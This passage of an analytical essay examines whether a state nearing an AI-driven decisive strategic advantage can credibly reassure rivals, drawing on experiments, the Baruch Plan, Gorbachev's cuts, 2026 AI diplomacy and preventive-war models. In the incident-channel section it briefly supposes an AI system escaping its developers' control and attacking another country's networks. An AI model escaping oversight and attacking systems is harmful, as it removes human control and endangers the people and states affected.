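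These studies measure people's stated beliefs. Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), also includes a game in which people played through a power shift, and the result bears more directly on a leading state and its rival.

Sixty-four students at MIT played for money in pairs. Each pair bargained over a prize of 10 points in two stages. If they fought in the first stage, each would win half the prize and lose 2 points to the war, leaving both with 3. One player then grew stronger, so a war in the second stage would leave that player with 5 points and the other with 1. The player who would grow stronger could offer a generous division in the first stage, but didn't have to repeat the offer in the second.

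In theory the weaker player should always fight at once, but over the first five rounds only 75% of the games ended in war. The rest ended peacefully even though no one could enforce the stronger player's offer, so some weaker players took the risk of trusting it, or at least of waiting.

Other pairs played the same game with a third player who could attack both sides after a war and take whatever they had left. Of these games, 22% ended in war. The weaker player could see that the third player's presence made fighting worthless, even though it didn't make the stronger player's promises more reliable.

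In the last three rounds, the third player could attack only the weaker side. Among students who had played with a third player from the start, war remained about as rare as before. But the stronger players offered an average of 2.0 points in the second stage, compared with 3.2 when a war would have ruined them too. Some of that drop could reflect practice, since everyone played this version last, though the drop appeared as soon as the rules changed. This is weak evidence that people are less generous to the weaker side once they are safe themselves, which is what a rival fears from a state with a DSA.

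### How far this carries over to governments

Survey respondents are not officials, but this may be the smaller problem. Research that Cebul and colleagues cite finds that political elites are usually more patient than the public and better at anticipating what an opponent will do, so they should care more about whether an assurance will last. Cebul and colleagues also found similar results when they looked only at the respondents who most resembled policymakers. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018), which reports the Israeli experiment on threats described earlier, likewise found that costly signals influenced both leaders and the public.

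The situations differ much more than the people do. Superiority in the East China Sea falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and the United States in the story could still defend itself if China broke its word. Respondents also judged only whether China would later challenge American forces in the region. A rival facing a DSA has to judge whether a later government of the stronger state would destroy it, when it might have no means of resisting.

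These differences probably all make a rival's officials give more weight to power than the respondents did, and less to a good record, because the record comes from a time when the leading state could still be hurt. This is an inference, and no experiment can reproduce the fear of losing one's country. The surveys also asked Americans about China and Japan, while Chinese officials judging the United States would start from different memories, perhaps including that of Libya.

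### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest historical parallel to a leading state that wants to reassure a rival. The monopoly was weaker than it sounds, though, because in mid-1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs and the Soviet Union had a huge army in central Europe.

In 1946 the United States offered to stop making atomic bombs and to dispose of its existing ones once international controls were working. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous stage of atomic work. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added that punishment for violators must be certain and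 that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. Controls would follow, and the veto would stay.

The order mattered to Moscow because, under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs and factories. A body with a Western majority would have decided when the controls were good enough, and so when the United States had to disarm. If the Americans had then found a reason to delay, the Soviet Union could have done little about it. Even after disarming, the United States would still have had scientists and engineers who had already built a bomb.

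The US government saw the same danger in the sequence Gromyko proposed. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

Two governments could both want the final agreement and still reject each other's route to it, because the order of the steps determines which side bears the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed plan would have been worth 30 to the Soviet Union, but that it would have lost 20 if it gave up its project and the Americans then kept their bombs. The Soviet Union should have accepted Baruch's order only if it saw more than a 40% chance that the Americans would finish the job. Suppose also that a completed plan was worth 10 to the United States, which would have lost 40 if it disarmed first and the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret. The United States should have accepted Gromyko's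 order only if it was more than 80% sure that the Soviet Union would not do so.

In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect together. This compromise was less fair than it sounds, because a government can sign a ban in a day, while inspectors might need years to survey a country the size of the Soviet Union.

On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, reported to his government that the United States was seeking world supremacy. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security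 Council did not adopt the plan.

Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans promised. He had ordered an all-out effort to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin was less worried about an early atomic attack than about the Americans using the bomb to get their way over the postwar settlement. An assurance against attack would not have addressed this greater worry.

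The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, even during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949. This restraint did little to reassure Moscow, which kept working on its own bomb and tested it in August 1949. Because the Soviet Union could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe, four years of restraint could not show what the United States would do if nothing held it back.

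### Gorbachev's force cuts

The standard example of successful reassurance comes from the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Altogether, Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

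The kind of forces Gorbachev offered to withdraw mattered more than the total number. NATO had long feared a sudden armoured attack across Germany, and he proposed to remove the units best suited to one, including assault troops and equipment for crossing rivers. Western governments could check by satellite and on the ground whether the tanks had gone. A Soviet leader who planned to attack would have needed these units, while one who wanted only to defend the country would have lost much less by removing them. Andrew Kydd, whose two-round model was described earlier, treats Gorbachev's concessions as a leading case of costly reassurance.

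Even so, Gorbachev's speech did not persuade everyone. The next month Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush ordered a long policy review before responding. Sceptics suspected that the Soviet Union wanted time to repair its economy before competing again. The cuts were consistent with that, because a hostile government short of money would also have wanted to spend less on tanks.

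This first reaction resembles that of the respondents in *Quick on the Draw*, who discounted even large withdrawals. American opinion shifted more decisively during 1989, when Gorbachev let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. By then the West had seen him accept a heavy loss that he still had the force to prevent. The December speech was one of several steps, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

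The case is a poor guide to a leading state. The Soviet Union was declining, so the West could expect to be better able to resist it each year. And if the West had misjudged Gorbachev, it would still have had its nuclear weapons and most of its army. A rival facing a DSA can't expect its position to improve, and it would have no such forces to fall back on if it misjudged the leading state. But a leading state could still make the same kind of gesture. Gorbachev gave up the particular forces that made an attack possible, and he did not ask his opponents to disarm first.

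### AI in 2026

Nobody in Washington has offered anything comparable for AI. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a national security imperative. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the president still held this position at the end of September.

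An aggressive government could have written this language, but so could a restrained one, because a government can want to win a commercial race and still respect other countries' sovereignty. Much of the language is also meant for American voters and companies. Chinese leaders have objected to the prospect of a closed field. A few days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He listed the short supply of AI chips among the obstacles and proposed a global organisation for cooperation.

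The most visible acts of restraint have come from companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that the head of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

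In August, OpenAI also said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards in place.

These pauses are costly, and they are good evidence that the company fears losing control of its systems. They are weak evidence of how the American government would treat China if the systems worked perfectly, since an aggressive government would also want obedient AI. The company can end a pause whenever it likes, and it made no promise to China.

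Company policies can also change quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, described the change as a sign of where the industry was going. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American company will slow down for safety only when it is comfortably ahead of China.

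If Chinese analysts treat American firms as an arm of the state, as some did after AlphaGo, they might give Washington some credit for the pauses, but they would also have reason to take the president's words as the policy behind the companies' work. If they share the negativity bias that American respondents showed, the talk of dominance will influence them more than the pauses.

The clearest signal from the two governments came after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. In a statement the next day, reported by the Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), China called the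 dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the other name.

The difference in names may mean little, or it may mean that Beijing wants to discuss AI in general, including trade and access to chips, and not only the most powerful future systems. The next exchange is due by November, so the dialogue has had little time to produce more than the channel and the timetable.

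An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick and honest explanation might stop China from thinking the attack was deliberate. But an aggressive leading state would want such a channel as well as a restrained one, since both want to avoid an accidental war. The dialogue would become evidence of restraint if the United States used it to accept limits that an aggressive government would dislike, such as inspections or a verified ban on using AI against nuclear deterrents.

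### Which positions the findings favour

| Finding | Position it favours | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Military superiority weakens an assurance (Cebul and colleagues) | The obstacle is future power | Modest, because the effect is small, though a DSA would be a much larger advantage |
| Keeping an earlier agreement strengthens an assurance (Cebul and colleagues) | A rising state can reveal its intentions | Modest, because the rival in the story could still defend itself |
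| Breaking a commitment to peace costs a state some trust (Takei) | The leading state should bind itself with penalties | Weak, because nobody has shown that the cost is large enough to deter |
| Receivers respond less to sunk costs than senders expect (Quek) | Costs paid either way cannot show restraint | Indirect, because the experiments concern threats and the reason for the failure may be psychological |
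| A third player prevents most wars in a game with a power shift (Quek) | Changing what each side can gain works better than promises | Fairly strong within the game, which is very simple |
| The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan | The obstacle is future power, and any joint halt depends on the order of steps | Moderate, because Stalin may have wanted a bomb in any case |
| The West came to believe Gorbachev | Giving up the means of attack reassures | Strong for a declining state, weak for a rising one |
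| American companies paused some AI training in 2026 | None | The pauses concern control of AI systems, not the treatment of other countries |

The evidence best supports the reassurance school in cases where the receiver could have survived a broken promise. Bismarck's neighbours had armies, and the West had nuclear weapons when it decided to trust Gorbachev. Gaddafi, by contrast, gave up his nuclear programme and later had much less to deter an attack with. A leading state that wants its rival to believe it may therefore have to leave the rival able to defend itself, at least until the promise has lasted long enough to be credible.

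## Would a rival strike first?

A rival that does not believe the leading state's assurances may still decide not to attack. An attack would hurt both sides and might fail, and the danger it was meant to prevent might never arrive. If governments seldom go to war over threats of this kind, the leading state has less need to prove its restraint.

### What earlier shifts in power led to

Graham Allison, in *Destined for War* (2017), counted sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. That rate is probably too high to use as a guide, because the list favours famous confrontations and counts wars regardless of which side started them or why. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, starts by contrast from the observation that nations rise and fall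 all the time, and that large shifts in relative power do not always cause war.

A preventive motive depends on the shift in power that a government expects, which is harder to measure than a shift that has already happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Curtis Bell and Jesse Johnson, 2015) estimated these expectations and found that war was more likely when states could expect a large shift. Preventive war could still be rare. Suppose that one pair of states in 1,000 goes to war in an ordinary year, and that a large expected shift triples the risk. Of every 1,000 pairs facing such a shift, 997 would still stay at peace that year.

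*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) studies the narrower question of when governments attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000. Governments were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign-policy interests diverged, and if the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

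Germany in 1914 is the classic case of a government that went to war because it feared a rival's growing strength. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win one. Jagow disagreed. Historians still argue about how much this fear drove Germany's decisions in July, since it also wanted to support Austria and hoped that Britain would stay out. Germany lost the war, about two million soldiers, its monarchy and part of its territory.

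The United States made the opposite choice about China half a century later. President Kennedy worried about a Chinese atomic bomb, and his officials studied ways to destroy the plants that would make one. In 1963 he had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In the terms of Patell and Guest's model, American officials had decided that V_B, their loss from letting the shift happen, was small.

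Iran is the most recent case. Israel began bombing its nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States joined in, dropping very heavy bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that her agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, so it could have quickly switched to building one.

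The strikes delayed the programme without resolving the dispute over it. The Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years, while an early intelligence assessment put it at a few months. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium, and United Nations sanctions returned in September. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign. Data centres may be no harder to rebuild than enrichment plants, so a rival might also have to strike them more than once. In the running example, a rival that expected to have to strike three times would lose 30 by striking, not 10, compared with 50 if it were exploited. This would raise its threshold for striking from a 20% chance of exploitation to 60%.

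Iran and the China of 1964 were both much weaker than the states that considered attacking them, and neither had nuclear weapons. A rival that wanted to stop an AI-based decisive strategic advantage would have to attack a stronger, nuclear-armed state. No government has yet started a preventive war against a nuclear power, which is reassuring, but no government has yet faced such an advantage either.

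### Attacking on suspicion

Iran's case shows that an attacker may not wait for proof. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains why this can be rational. The threat of war deters a build-up that everyone can see, but a state that can invest in secret may hope to finish the build-up before its opponent finds out. The opponent knows this, so it may attack even without conclusive evidence.

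Suppose that a secret programme costs the leading state 20 and would bring it a DSA, which it would exploit for a gain of 100. The other values are the same as in the running example. If the rival detects the programme, it strikes. If it finds nothing, it has to decide whether to strike without knowing whether a programme exists. If the rival never struck without evidence, the leading state would always want to start a programme, but if it always did, the rival would always strike. In equilibrium, the leading state therefore starts a programme only some of the time, and a rival that finds nothing strikes only some of the time.

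| Chance that the rival detects a programme | How often the leading state has one | How often the rival strikes after finding nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against a state with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 70% | 73% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% | 56% | 63% | 59% |
| 70% | 45% | 13% | 41% | 17% |
| 75% | Never | Never | None | None |

In the second row, the rival finds nothing in five cases out of six. The leading state is hiding a programme in one in five of those cases. That is exactly the rival's 20% threshold for striking, so the rival is indifferent between striking and waiting. It strikes just often enough to make the leading state indifferent too. In nearly six in ten of the resulting wars, the rival attacks an innocent target.

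Once the chance of detection reaches about 73%, a programme is no longer worth the risk, and the rival has no reason to strike when it finds nothing. Inspections that would miss one programme in four can therefore be enough to keep the peace.

Debs and Monteiro also find that states are more likely to attack innocent targets when preventive wars are more effective, because an attacker that expects quick and lasting success needs less evidence. They apply their model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. American investigators reported a year later that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

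Like Iraq, a restrained leading state could have nothing to hide but be unable to prove it. Letting the rival see more would help even if the rival distrusted the leader's intentions. But AI is already hard to observe from outside, and Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects it to get harder once developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. He thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, but warns that it could backfire if a government learned enough about its opponent's AI to become more worried.

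Openness would also achieve less where commercial and military progress are hard to tell apart, because inspectors with full access could still disagree with their hosts about what they had found.

### The case that AI will not cause a preventive war

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, are among the most sceptical that a rival would start a preventive war over AI. In 2025 Zachary Burdette and three colleagues published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Patell and Guest place this group at the low end of the range of views on how probable such a war is, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

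Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. RAND later published a version of this work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) quotes its finding that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

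This is a demanding set of beliefs. A government that expects only a modest military advantage has little to fear from waiting. One that expects the advantage to develop slowly can put off the decision, and one that expects it to be brief can try to catch up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add practical reasons to doubt that a rival would strike first. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop another country's AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

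Whether a rival strikes first may depend as much on how harmless the leading state's AI looks as on the risk of retaliation. A reader of Delaney's essay on war predicted that even superintelligence would look mostly like a benign commercial product, and that its military uses would spread too gradually to provoke anyone. On this view, other governments would respond as they did when armies adopted computers. If so, a rival might notice the danger only after its chance to act had passed. That would prevent a war but leave the rival open to exploitation.

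### The case that it might

The sceptics describe how governments think now, but their opponents argue that governments will think differently once AI is much more powerful. Delaney argues that a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a DSA, after which no treaty could restrain it. That prospect would give other countries a strong self-interested reason to attack first. Hendrycks and his co-authors take much the same view when they argue that states will sabotage each other's AI projects.

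In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through some kind of attack. Together these imply a 42% chance of such an attack. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of a successful Chinese campaign about 25%.

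The 42% covers attacks ranging from cyberattacks and cut cables to nuclear strikes. Delaney thinks the more extreme ones are much less likely, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of war. He also lists reasons China might hold back. It has no obvious moment to act, and physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence.

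Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be especially likely if other governments could see that a country's AI systems were improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

The Cuban missile crisis is a useful comparison because Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war, not a certainty. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. In the running example, a rival that would lose 45 from a nuclear war would take an action certain to cause one only if it thought exploitation was more than 90% likely. But if a blockade or a limited strike would stop the DSA with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the expected loss would be 15 and the threshold only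 30%. The absence of wars between nuclear powers is therefore weaker evidence about the risks that a frightened government might take. However, Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, while a Chinese leader would have to take a similar risk based on a forecast about software.

A war could also start for another reason and then spread to attacks on AI. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In the model, the rival would already have taken on much of the losses from war, so striking the leading state's AI would add little to them. An attack seems more likely to come about this way than through a decision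 made in peacetime.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Much of this disagreement depends on whether superintelligence would lead to a DSA at all. Another reader of Delaney's essay, who had studied the question, put the chance below 10%. Suppose the rival is certain that the leading state will develop superintelligence alone and thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading state is aggressive. If the rival agrees with Delaney and puts the chance of a DSA at, say, 60%, the risk of exploitation is 30%, and in the running example it strikes. If the rival agrees with his reader and puts the chance at 10%, the risk is 5% and it waits.

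Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a DSA. To overcome them, the leading state might use AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, build a missile defence that almost nothing could get through, or disable the systems that transmit launch orders. Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani's article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), among other work, for the view that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold for this to work. They also cite forthcoming research for the conclusion that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to produce a DSA.

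*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House and RAND collection edited by Jim Mitre and others, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities within reach of more people. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that a country could defeat attempts to disable its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The threatened country would also have AI, which it could use to hide its weapons. Edward Geist, whose view Lonergan summarises, expects AI to be so useful for deception that it will act as a "fog of war machine" and help nuclear deterrence survive. Delaney notes that governments can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and he thinks an attempt to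 jam every launcher with tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

To escape unharmed, the leading state would have to stop nearly all of its rival's warheads. Suppose the rival has 600, and the leading state destroys 95% of them on the ground and shoots down 90% of the rest. On average, three would reach their targets. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others, the chance that none got through would be about 5%. For an even chance of escaping unharmed, the leading state would have to stop about 99.9% of the 600. It would also have to trust its estimate, even though it could never test the whole plan in advance.

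Nobody can be confident about what a superintelligence could or couldn't do. Rendall and his co-authors compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But anything it designed would still have to obey physics, and someone would have to build enough of it before the other side adapted. A leading state also doesn't need perfect safety to have a decisive strategic advantage, only a level of retaliation it is willing to bear. An aggressive government that would accept the loss of three cities could reach that level much more easily than one that would accept none.

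The rival can respond by building more warheads and hiding them better, which would harm it much less than a war would. China's stockpile grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China probably had other reasons for this, but a larger stockpile makes an AI-based DSA harder to achieve. However, a government that doubts its own deterrent may become quicker to fire in a crisis, even if its doubts are mistaken.

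### A lead of a few months

The rival's fear also depends on how far ahead the leading state is. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says the American lead over China in frontier AI models, which people once assumed was more than a year, has shrunk to two or three months. The article gives no source for this figure, which measures the quality of models. It argues that using AI throughout an economy and an army matters more, and that China may be ahead in this.

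If the gap is that small, China has a better option than attacking. Delaney thinks it may be confident that it can stay close behind, perhaps with the help of stolen models. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American DSA to be temporary, in which case the United States needs to reassure the rival only until it catches up. Turning an AI system's ideas into weapons also takes time. If that took three years and China was three months behind, China would have comparable AI for most of the time the United States was building its new forces.

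A small lead would be much less comforting if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This suggests that its leaders do not yet see superintelligence as decisive and so have little reason to attack now. Not racing could also leave China further behind if they later changed their minds.

### How doubt keeps the peace

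Several moderate doubts can together prevent a strike. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival sees a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, a 50% chance that the leading state will reach one if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the leading state would then exploit it. The risk of exploitation is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This is below the 20% threshold, so the rival waits, even though it thinks the leading state is as likely to be aggressive as restrained.

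| A DSA is possible | The leading state reaches it | It exploits the DSA | Risk of exploitation | Expected loss from waiting | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25 | Waits |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 11.25 | Strikes |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% | 20.25 | Strikes |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 16.2% | 8.1 | Waits |

As doubts about the technology disappear, the rival's view of the leading state's motives matters more. In the first row, the rival would wait even if it put the chance of aggression at 80%, but in the last two rows it would wait only if it put that chance below about 25%.

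*Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. The paper argues that commitment problems still cause war, but that models without this uncertainty predict too much of it.

*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarises a RAND paper which finds that uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage states from taking great risks. Which effect is stronger may depend on what the rival expects to learn and when. Suppose the rival starts with the beliefs in the first row and will learn in a year, while it can still strike, whether a DSA is possible. If a DSA is impossible, the danger is over. If it is possible, the risk of exploitation rises to 25% and the rival strikes.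 The chance of war is therefore one in two, although the rival has no reason to attack today. If the rival would learn the answer too late to act on it, it would not attack at all.

Clark notes that, given the RAND findings, explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world might give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. He thinks most people would immediately prefer to inform them, but he does not consider the argument for doing so airtight. In the second row of the table, the rival's greater belief in the technology is enough to start a war, even though its opinion of the leading state has not worsened.

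### Why doubt does not rescue sunk costs

Doubt about whether the leading state will obtain a DSA makes the rival less likely to strike, but it does not make a sunk cost better evidence of restraint. Let q be the chance that the leading state obtains a DSA if the rival waits. An aggressive state that sacrifices m can expect qV_D − m, while one that refuses and provokes a war gets −c. An aggressive state will therefore accept any sacrifice up to qV_D + c, while a restrained state will still accept no more than c.

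With the first two doubts at 50% each, q is 25%. The aggressive state's limit falls from 110 to 35, but the restrained state's limit stays at 10. An aggressive state would therefore still make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, and this is true for any q above zero.

The relevant q is the leading state's own estimate of its chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which may differ from the rival's estimate. Even if the rival thinks a DSA is unlikely, the leading state's government may be aggressive, know that a DSA is close, and be willing to give up almost anything for a year without conflict.

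Doubt about whether the leading state will gain a DSA helps more with measures that reduce the danger itself. If a DSA were certain, a leading state that was as likely to be aggressive as not would have to give up 60% of its advantage to make waiting safe enough for the rival. If the chance of a DSA is only 50%, the rival's expected loss falls from 25 to 12.5, and giving up 20% is enough.

### When war costs more than exploitation

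The rival has no motive for war if war would be worse for it than exploitation. Patell and Guest assume that V_B is greater than c, but a full nuclear exchange could kill much of the rival's population and destroy it as an organised state. If the rival would lose 60 from war and 50 from exploitation, it would lose more by striking than by waiting, even if exploitation were certain.

This is probably the strongest reason to expect peace between nuclear powers, but it depends on whose losses count. Delaney would call China almost totally disempowered if its Communist Party lost power, or if the country survived but was no longer a great power. Most Chinese citizens would surely prefer either outcome to a nuclear war. Some party leaders might not, especially if they expected to be safe in a bunker or thought the other side would back down first. As the Cuban missile crisis showed, leaders may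 also take steps that could lead to a war they would never choose outright.

### Restraint that raises the alarm

A leading state that relies on its rival's doubts has to be careful how it shows restraint, because a large sacrifice can suggest that a DSA is close. The sacrifice could therefore cause a war even if it improved the rival's opinion of the leading state's motives.

Suppose the rival begins with 50% for each of its three estimates, so the risk of exploitation is 12.5%. The leading state then makes a dramatic gesture, and the rival believes it and lowers its estimate of the chance of exploitation from 50% to 35%. But the rival also concludes that the leading state must know something, and raises the other two estimates to 80%. The risk is now 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35, or 22.4%, and a rival that would have waited decides to strike. To keep the risk below the threshold, the gesture would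 have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation to about 31%.

The size of this effect depends on whether the rival already believes what it has heard about AI. American leaders have spoken openly about what they expect from it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and as early as 2024 an official commission recommended a national project to reach AGI. A Chinese official who believed such statements would learn little more about the technology from a gesture of restraint, but one who had dismissed them as salesmanship might learn a great deal, because a government has less reason to constrain itself over a technology it does not believe in.
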